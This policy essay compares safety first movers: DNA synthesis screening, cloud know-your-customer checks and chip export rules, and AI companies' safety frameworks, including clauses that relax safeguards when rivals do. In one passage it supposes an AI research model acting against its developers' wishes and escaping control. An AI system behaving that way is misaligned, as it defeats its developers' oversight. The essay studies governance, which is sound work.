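DNA suppliers have been going first for much longer than AI companies have. A few were checking orders for dangerous sequences in the early 2000s, and five of the largest agreed on a common standard in 2009. The US government didn't tie its research grants to screening until 2024. Before that, the suppliers that screened had only their example and some voluntary guidance to persuade the rest.

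### How competitors settled on one protocol

The suppliers that screened early had selfish reasons as well as public-spirited ones. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that Congress made it a crime in 2004 to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine, and suppliers worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices. In June 2006, a Guardian reporter had a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. That summer, seven companies formed an association, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for rules they considered sensible. The association relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

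A group of German suppliers then drafted a code of conduct under which software compared each order with known sequences and a human expert judged the matches. The experts were expensive, and in 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a faster and cheaper alternative that checked orders automatically against a fixed list, with no human review. Critics said this was worse than what many companies already did, and the two companies had withdrawn it by September. On 19 November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol closely resembled the German code and included expert review.

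The German firms seem to have influenced larger competitors that had first tried to undercut them. But the US government was preparing its own guidance and published a draft eight days after the consortium's announcement, so the competitors may have been trying to satisfy the government.

### What members do and what it costs them

IGSC members compare every order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with public databanks. They also translate the DNA into the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. An expert reviews each match, then accepts the order, rejects it or investigates the customer further. Members keep records for eight years. They sell sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories and, under the 2024 version of the protocol, don't sell them to resellers that won't identify the final users.

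A company must show that it can screen before it joins the consortium, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium does not require members to be tested again. A member's screening could therefore fall behind without the other members noticing. After nearly all the members in the MIT test shipped the influenza fragments, the IGSC called the test misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, the IGSC argued that the suppliers knew the orders were linked to prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened correctly. IFP acknowledges the dispute over methods but says that several unpublished studies also found inadequate screening across the industry.

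The cost of screening matters more as DNA gets cheaper. The genetic material for poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and costs less than $1,000 today, by IFP's estimate, but experts' time has not become cheaper. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that people were already questioning whether voluntary screening would remain feasible. In 2020, suppliers and others told the US government that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short strands.

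Software for checking sequences is now free, so most of the remaining expense is checking customers. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the assisted one less than 2%. Repeat orders spread the cost, but a supplier with thin margins and many small customers would notice the difference.

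In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) warn that suppliers that screen may also lose customers who want quick delivery and few questions. The public has no reason to want these customers to go elsewhere, since most of them are presumably honest.

### What the 80% measures

The consortium's best-known statistic, that its five founding companies accounted for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, comes from its founding announcement. ATUM, one of the five and then called DNA2.0, reproduces the announcement in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Bionity's report of the announcement attributes the estimate to the companies themselves.

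Other publications soon changed what the number referred to. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009), in European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, described it as a share of the synthetic DNA market, and GEN, a biotechnology magazine, described it as a share of all synthesized genes. These could be very different quantities, because a company with large, underused factories has a bigger share of capacity than of sales, and the market for synthetic DNA includes short strands as well as genes.

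The consortium had 23 members by 2022, yet its reported share was the same as in 2009. A later IGSC statement on SynBioBeta said that the group had "grown to represent" about 80% of capacity, and IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* gives roughly 80% of "the industry". New members may have joined just fast enough to keep pace with a growing market, but it seems at least as likely that people kept repeating the 2009 estimate without measuring again.

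A count of companies gives a much lower number. If all 23 members sold gene-length DNA, they would make up about 12% of the roughly 200 suppliers that IFP counts worldwide, but some members don't make genes at all. A wrongdoer who picked a supplier at random would reach a member only about one time in nine.

Sentinel Bio's target for 2030 is also 80%, but of companies, which would be 160 of the 200. Membership grew from 5 to 23 in 13 years, and at that pace it would take about another century to reach 160. Companies can screen without joining, so membership understates how far screening has spread. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that suppliers widely followed the government's voluntary guidance. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes smaller suppliers as still inconsistent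 in 2024.

### What suppliers told interviewers

Comparing members with similar companies outside the consortium would show what membership adds. Kane and Parker (2024) came closest to this in *Screening State of Play*. They approached 56 organisations in the autumn of 2023, and 18 answered. Fourteen of those were member companies and one was the IGSC itself. The other three didn't make genes from scratch, so any difference between them and the members could reflect their line of business.

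Those three thought the consortium's protocol didn't apply to their work. Two of them, one making short strands and one copying existing DNA, followed no screening rules because they believed none were relevant. None of the three had a formal procedure for reporting suspicious orders.

Members' screening practices differed a lot. Six screened only sequences of at least 200 letters, the minimum in the protocol at the time, while the rest set a lower limit or screened everything. Of all 18 respondents, seven tested their screening regularly or at random. Seven knew that they could report a suspicious order to the FBI, but only four were sure that their company's procedure called for it.

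The consortium also has its own system for members to warn each other about suspicious orders and customers. Members don't have to use it, and only one mentioned it unprompted. Using it more would help stop buyers who try several members, and should put little burden on those members.

Most established IGSC members told Kane and Parker that screening had a noticeable cost, mainly the time people spend on flagged orders. Many thought the cost reasonable given the consequences of making something dangerous, and seven respondents passed some of it on to customers. Companies that found the cost intolerable are unlikely to have joined the IGSC or agreed to an interview, so these answers are weak evidence about the suppliers a first mover would still have to persuade.

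The best sign that the consortium's example worked is that all four new companies in the study had joined before they finished designing their own screening, and the protocol strongly shaped their plans. Members get the pathogen database and advice from more experienced suppliers, which a newcomer would otherwise have to pay for or do without. An established supplier that has never screened gains less from joining, because it has to add a cost to a business that already works.

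### From voluntary guidance to a condition on grants

In its 2010 guidance, the US health department asked suppliers to do roughly what IGSC members were already doing. Some in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than their own. It was voluntary, even for researchers with federal grants. Officials began to review it in 2018, let the review lapse and restarted it in 2020. The revised guidance, issued in October 2023, covered RNA and single-stranded DNA, lowered the length to be screened from 200 letters to 50, and added recommendations for makers of benchtop synthesizers.

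A 2024 White House framework went further. It was to require federally funded researchers, from 26 April 2025, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared that they screened. IFP credits the framework with spreading screening in the United States and abroad, although suppliers only had to vouch for themselves. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to produce a new version within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues say the order rescinded the framework, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says the framework stayed in force until officials revised it. Some researchers no longer knew which rules applied.

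The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 letters or more through software NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders. Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

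Federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide. If the funded customers also account for three-quarters of US spending, the policy directly covers between 22% and 30% of the world market. It could affect more of the market, because a supplier that installs verified software for its grant-funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone.

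A wrongdoer can still go to a supplier that sells only to private customers. Certification may make such suppliers easier to identify, since researchers need to know who is certified. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* report, Esvelt also warns that someone could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. In the same report, the bioengineer Drew Endy says that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money.

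Only Congress can extend the requirement to private buyers. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the Senate bill, which would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen, and would subject suppliers to audits and test orders. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill with support from both parties, introduced on 31 August. NTI is aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

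| Place | Measure | Who would have to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Health department guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| United States | White House framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
| United States | National screening policy, 2026 | Researchers with federal funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Phasing in; full force in October 2027 |
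| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Under S. 3741, all suppliers selling to US customers | Not enacted |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Under consideration; adoption expected in 2027 |
| China | No national policy | Nobody | Some large suppliers belong to the IGSC |

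The entries for the UK, the EU and China are based on Mehta and Hopkins's October survey. The EU's proposal is the strictest of these measures, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. China matters most for coverage, because a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA are there. The consortium got two large Chinese companies, BGI and Tsingke, to join, something no American law could have done directly. The US grant rules also give foreign suppliers a reason to screen, as they did for the German supplier.

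### Why suppliers ask for a law

DNA suppliers that screen have repeatedly asked for regulation. The American companies Twist and Ginkgo endorsed bills modelled on the 2024 framework. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June in which leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI call on Congress to make screening compulsory.

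Like Schelling's hockey players, suppliers that already screen want a rule that binds everyone, and it would add little to their costs. A legal standard could also protect them if something went wrong, because they could show that they had complied. And every supplier would suffer if customers or governments turned against the industry after an attack with synthetic DNA.

A law could also benefit large suppliers at the expense of small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big companies can comply more easily and that regulators may end up protecting them. Free screening software and cheaper customer checks would reduce this risk. The requests for a law are therefore good evidence that screening puts a company at a disadvantage, but weaker evidence that any particular bill is well designed.

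The wider biotechnology industry has not always agreed either. In 2021, a bill in Maryland would have made suppliers obtain a certificate or pay up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed the bill, arguing for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it.

### Whether the consortium hastened a law or delayed it

IFP argues that voluntary screening paved the way for legislation by showing that it was feasible on an industrial scale. Later rules and guidance drew on this voluntary work. A 2022 California law directs state universities to consider the IGSC's criteria when they buy DNA, and the 2023 federal guidance adopted the IGSC's idea of selling worrying sequences only to "bona fide" customers. An IGSC working group also became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which has sorted more than 1.1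 million sequences by risk for regulators to use.

The IGSC deserves less credit for the free software that makes it affordable to comply with a screening law. One of the main programs, SecureDNA, began at MIT, and another grew out of work by NTI and the World Economic Forum. The IGSC's own database is for members.

Voluntary screening may have delayed a law. In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards for screening and a rule that grant recipients buy only from suppliers that met them. A government working group chose voluntary guidance instead, and the grant rule took another 17 years. During that time, officials could point to an industry that seemed to be policing itself, and the 80% figure made the remaining gap look small.

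Even a short delay in passing a law could have outweighed the good that voluntary screening did. Suppose voluntary screening stopped 10% of attempts from 2009 to 2026, a law would have stopped 60%, and nobody would have screened otherwise. Over those 17 years, the consortium would have prevented as much harm as a law does in less than three. If it delayed a law by longer than that, the public would have been worse off. Delay also does more harm if screening is becoming less effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that new ways of assembling genomes from short strands mean that screening only gene-length orders is not enough.

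The working group met in 2007, two years before the IGSC existed, so the consortium didn't cause the group's preference for guidance, though it may have made that choice easier to keep to. According to Epstein and colleagues, the group preferred guidance because officials could update it easily and wouldn't need a new regulatory apparatus. Scientists also disagreed about which sequences were dangerous.

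Short strands offer a rough comparison with genes, because most makers of short strands didn't screen them. If voluntary screening had made officials complacent about genes, they would probably have acted sooner on short strands. But they left short strands out of the 2010 guidance and covered them only in 2023. This is weak evidence that the consortium didn't cause the delay, since officials also thought short strands were less dangerous and harder to screen.

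Governments eventually acted because the COVID-19 pandemic and advances in AI made the danger seem more urgent. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, including reports, letters and bills that didn't pass. The IGSC was active through most of both periods, so it doesn't explain the increase. As with Google's watermark, the early adopters seem to have made a rule easier to write once other events had created demand for it.

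Government records could help test this conclusion. If officials cited the industry's own screening when they let the 2018 review lapse, the consortium probably did delay a law. It would also help to know when non-members began screening. If many started before the 2024 framework, they were following the consortium's example, but if nearly all started afterwards, they were responding to the grant rule. In Congress, the things to watch are whether opponents of the two bills argue that voluntary screening is enough, and whether IGSC members still support a law once it subjects their own screening to audits and surprise test orders.

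## Customer checks by cloud computing firms

In cloud computing, the call for a law came before customer checks did, unlike in DNA synthesis, where suppliers screened orders before asking for a law. By 2023 Microsoft was asking for know-your-customer checks on AI developers, and that year Egan and Heim described how the US government could require them.

### What the seller would check and report

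Egan and Heim's threshold, roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, applies to a customer's total use over time. The seller's system would raise warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

Cloud firms should know about most such customers in advance. A project of that size needs thousands of chips, which are scarce enough that customers have to reserve them, and sales staff usually negotiate the contract because it runs to tens of millions of dollars. The computing total also includes trial runs, and a whole project can take two to four times as much computing as the final training. A customer could therefore trigger the check with a model that took only a quarter to a half as much computing as GPT-4.

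Besides the customer's company documents, the cloud firm would collect the nationality, home address, date of birth and government ID number of each owner and key manager. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include funding with no clear source, large flows of data to a country of concern, directors who work for research institutions there, or a request for far more computing than the leading models need. Some honest companies would show one of these signs, but customers who were reported would not automatically be refused service.

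The customer's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. The amount of computing may not reveal the purpose either, because training a model and running a finished one for millions of users can both take enormous amounts. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, which tends to differ between the two uses and is already part of the order.

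The check should be cheap relative to the sale. If a thorough investigation cost $100,000, it would add 0.2% to a $50 million contract, a far smaller share than a human check adds to a first DNA order. A cloud company that goes first therefore risks little money on the checks. Its larger risk is losing honest customers who would rather not answer the questions.

### Support for checks, and actual checks

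Microsoft wanted a programme that would also bind its competitors. It is much less clear that Microsoft or any other large cloud company ran the full check on AI developers before a rule required it. The account checks that vendors reported in the *Beyond Training* survey were less extensive than the full check.

Egan and Heim think cloud companies may already do something like know-your-customer (KYC) checks on large orders, to make sure they get paid. But a credit check only shows that the customer can pay, and a front company for a foreign military would probably pass it.

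Some AI companies have gone further with their own models. OpenAI apparently has no legal duty to run the identity checks in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but the checks let it serve security firms that it would otherwise have to refuse. A cloud company that already rents chips to anyone who can pay would gain no new customers from such checks, so OpenAI's example is little evidence of whether cloud companies will follow.

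### The 2024 proposal and the rules after it

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud companies identify every foreign customer before opening an account, even for a free trial. The companies would record the customer's name, address, owners, payment details and internet addresses, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers would have to do the same. A US company that knew a reseller had failed to fix its checks would have to drop that reseller within 30 days.

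Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes a second duty. Cloud companies would have to report any deal if they knew, or thought it highly probable, that it could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

The proposal covered far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, but it exempted customers whose owners were all American. It also let cloud companies apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran a good programme against abuse, and joining a consortium to share data on suspicious activity would count in their favour. Sharing data might have been the proposal's most useful feature, since a customer can otherwise split a project between sellers who don't compare records.

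The proposal had not become a rule by March 2025 and seems to have stalled. It rested on two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025. The other relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump has extended to April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The department could therefore probably still revive the identity checks.

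A June 2026 bill also suggests that there is no general duty to report. The Cloud Security Act, described in IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

Meanwhile, the government approached the problem through its controls on chip exports.

| Date | Measure | What it asked of those who rent out computing | What became of it |
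|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Proposed rule on cloud customers | Identify all foreign customers; report training of certain large models | Apparently never finished |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Treat training certain models for some foreign companies as a warning sign | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Rule on chip exports to China | Chinese recipients of licensed chips must screen remote users | Published in the Federal Register |
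| June 2026 | Cloud Security Act | Nothing compulsory; companies may report suspected misuse | Introduced in the House |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Get a licence before chips abroad serve companies from China and certain other countries on a large scale | In force since 19 November |

There was also a draft rule to require US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but the department withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

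A cloud company that introduced full customer checks in early 2024, expecting the law to require the same of its rivals within a year, would still have been waiting almost three years later. Anthropic took a much smaller risk with its watermark in August 2026, because the EU had already passed its law and set the deadline.

### What the November rule covers

The United States stopped selling its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that officials had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export.

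The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap. It applies when a data centre abroad provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will serve such companies. A data centre that starts serving them later needs one too. Sellers must therefore investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

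Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about two years to match outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4.

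The rule therefore reaches much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's scheme would. But it measures how much computing a data centre provides at one time, not a customer's total use, so a customer can stay below the threshold by training for longer. A customer could also rent from several separate data centres, because the rule adds up chips only across linked ones. Spreading a training run this way is slow, though, because the chips need fast connections to each other.

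Another weakness is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. A cloud company that cannot see its customer's code may find it hard to tell whether the customer is running a recommender system or training a language model.

### Where a refused customer could go

Chinese companies have already used foreign data centres as a substitute, but they were responding to a ban on buying chips, not to identity checks. Nobody has published how many would otherwise have bought chips or gone without. The new rule gives data centres that serve Chinese companies on this scale 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

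Resellers and other intermediaries are a second route. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, $12 billion buys 400,000 chips. If 1% of them were diverted, that would be 4,000 chips, more than five times the new threshold.

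A refused customer could also buy its own hardware, though US law restricts this for Chinese companies even outside China. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023. Companies inside China can buy some chips. The January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau of up to half the quantity sold for use in the United States. China is also developing its own AI chips.

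Alternative suppliers are still much more concentrated than in DNA synthesis. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough electrical power for a large training run, most of them owned by American technology companies. Only a minority held AI chips. The range is wide because little was known about the number of alternatives, and identity checks would help to provide the missing information.

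Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy highly might move to countries with lighter rules, but they did not measure this. Cloud companies and foreign governments have complained about related measures. Morrison Foerster recall that industry and US allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the government abandoned it in May 2025. But that rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, a much heavier burden than an identity check, so the protests are little evidence of how many customers would leave over KYC alone.

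Better evidence may come soon. The government is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and sellers that expect to lose customers have a reason to say which customers and to which competitors, but also to exaggerate. Contracts that end after the February deadline will be more informative than these predictions.

### One company or one country

Suppose five American cloud companies each have 10,000 chips available, and foreign companies have 2,500 in total. A customer with something to hide wants 10,000 chips for three months. If one American company refuses, the customer can sign with any of the other four, losing perhaps a few weeks. If all five refuse, the foreign companies' chips would need a year to do the same work.

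A national rule also drives away fewer honest customers than one company's checks do. Customers who dislike the questions could not avoid them by switching to another American cloud company and would have to go abroad, where there is less computing power to rent.

The delay lasts only while foreign capacity stays small. A contract worth tens of millions of dollars gives a foreign cloud company good reason to buy 7,500 more chips. The United States can prevent that only if the chips depend on American technology, as the most advanced ones mostly do. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips on countries that tolerate evasion. A single cloud company cannot make a comparable threat. In the laboratory experiments, too, leaders who could exclude others got far more cooperation than leaders who could only set an example.

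A dominant chip maker would be a better first mover than a cloud company. It could refuse to sell to data centres that don't check their customers, which would raise coverage both at home and abroad. But it would lose sales, and competition authorities might object to a dominant company dictating how its buyers do business.

Even a country's advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved every year, the customer's project would need an eighth as much after three years, and the foreign companies' 2,500 chips could finish it in about six weeks. The government could lower the threshold to keep up, but the checks would then cover many more customers and sellers, including small sellers for whom an investigation is a significant expense.

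### How bank checks spread

Banking is the closest precedent for a country that goes first. US banks had reporting duties from 1972, and international standards followed in 1989, when the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force. According to Egan and Heim, members write the Task Force's 40 recommendations, which include customer checks, into their own laws. The Task Force also names countries with poor safeguards and calls on members to examine customers from those countries more closely or take other measures against them.

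Customer checks in finance spread partly through American example, but also because large economies agreed on a standard and left others worse off if they ignored it. Financial intelligence units in 166 jurisdictions now share information through the Egmont Group. This sharing addresses the same weakness that lets a customer split an AI project between cloud companies.

It is harder to establish how much business moved to laxer banks, because money launderers hide both their money and any change of bank. After the Bank of Boston was penalized in 1985, American customers became more evasive, and shell companies later made it difficult to see who owned an account. Those customers found ways to keep using banks that checked their customers. Most of the payday lenders in Operation Choke Point did find other banks, but they were legal businesses.

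Moving money is also much easier than moving an AI project. A launderer can use almost any bank, while a large training run needs thousands of connected chips in one place. A group of countries much smaller than the Task Force's membership could therefore cover most of the supply, particularly if it included those that make the chips. This should also cost much less than the $274 billion that financial institutions worldwide spent on compliance in 2022, because the group would have to check only a few very large customers.

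In August 2023, the Task Force's list of high-risk countries included only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. This may mean its pressure worked on nearly every other country, or that many countries comply mainly on paper. A government that wants to know whether foreign data centres check their customers would have to test them with fake customers.

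## Refusal policies and safety commitments at AI companies

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the protections Anthropic would need before a model reached them. If the protections weren't ready, the company would pause, though no law required it to. Anthropic says it wants its approach to be "exportable", and supporters talk of a race to the top, in which a careful company sets a standard that rivals feel they have to match.

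### How the policies spread

OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework three months later, on 18 December. Google DeepMind was the third to publish a framework, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of its latest policy. That month, at a summit in Seoul, the major US developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow such frameworks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with a framework by October 2025, including Naver in South Korea and the Shanghai AI Lab.

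Anthropic's rivals may have adopted safety policies because of influences they shared with Anthropic, even though they appear to have followed its lead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the concept in 2023, so the rivals could have got it from METR too. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, and people at the two companies had worried about the same dangers for years.

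Government pressure explains the largest group of followers better than Anthropic's example does. The companies that made commitments in Seoul had until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones that month, and xAI published a draft. Anthropic's policy had been public for 17 months by then.

Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the content of the policies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reports that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites Anthropic's policy among the work it draws on, but it also cites OpenAI's policy, METR's work, UK government guidance and reports from an industry group.

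Governments would probably have obtained some kind of safety policy from the large developers anyway, perhaps later and in vaguer terms. If there was a 70% chance of that without Anthropic, its example added at most 30 percentage points to the chance that such policies became standard. An increase that large would still be far more than the 2.5 points the company in the earlier example needed to break even.

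Publishing a policy is much easier than obeying one. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, describes several alleged breaches. In August 2025, xAI set itself a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

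The OpenAI case is more debatable. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording of its policy was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. No outside body could settle the dispute before the release.

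Lawmakers then modeled rules on the early adopters' frameworks, as happened with DNA screening. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make a similar commitment.

However, the laws let the companies decide most of the content. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, so its more detailed promises stayed voluntary. OpenAI (2026) also wrote a separate document for California and the EU, and its Preparedness Framework still includes some practices that go beyond the law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

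### Clauses that tie a safeguard to a rival's

Several policies let a company relax a safeguard if a rival has released a comparable model without one. The rationale for these marginal-risk clauses is that a company should count only the risk its model adds to the risk that already exists. Refusing to help a terrorist supposedly prevents nothing if the terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model.

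Anthropic was also early to include an exception in its safety policy. According to Williams and colleagues, its 2023 policy had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic promised to consult governments before using it. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published wording that at least hinted at the same idea in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. If Anthropic's example helped to spread safety policies, it may also have helped to spread these exceptions.

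OpenAI's version drew criticism at once. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's summary: if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The full clause is stricter, requiring OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to back this up. It was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* gave a model the framework's highest rating for hacking ability for the first time.

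Under its current policy, from April 2026, Google considers rivals' models when it decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The policy doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for releasing a model that can do AI research, where part of the worry is that the AI itself will act against its developers' wishes. That distinction makes sense because a second uncontrolled system adds its own danger. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

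For misuse, the argument behind these clauses assumes that *d* and *k* in the earlier formula both equal 1, so that every refused user moves to the rival and does just as much harm there. If 90% move and the substitute lets them do 90% as much harm, refusals still prevent 19% of the harm that the company's own misusers would have done. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect that not all the harm would move to the rival. An attacker may not know which model is permissive or may find it hard to run. Two permissive models with different strengths can also be more useful to an attacker than either alone.

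The argument is even weaker for harm to ordinary users, such as bad health advice. That harm grows with the number of people who use an unprotected model, and most of them did not seek out a model without safeguards.

It is also hard to judge a rival's safeguards from outside. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025, it hadn't established whether its own model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. A company knows far less about a competitor's model, and it saves money if it concludes that the competitor's protections are weak.

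Small concessions can add up. If six companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each accepts a 5% increase in the total risk because it seems negligible, together they raise the risk by 34%. OpenAI has promised to stay above its weakest rival, which limits how far its safeguards can fall in one step, but that rival's safeguards can keep getting weaker.

An escape clause might be worth having if the alternative is no promise at all, since a company may commit to more when it can back out. The clause could also discourage a rival from cutting safeguards, if the rival values a careful industry and expects others to copy the cut. Companies have a legal reason to use such a clause sparingly. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that installs a safeguard and later removes it would find it hard to claim in court that it didn't foresee the danger.

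### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

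Anthropic had a second reason for rewriting its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But any company that promises to stop once a model can do something dangerous has the same problem if it also runs the test.

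According to GovAI, Anthropic used to commit to strong future protections by default, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Since the revision, it commits to less by default and promises more only if rivals do more or it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

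The new policy contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and it has or soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
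| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
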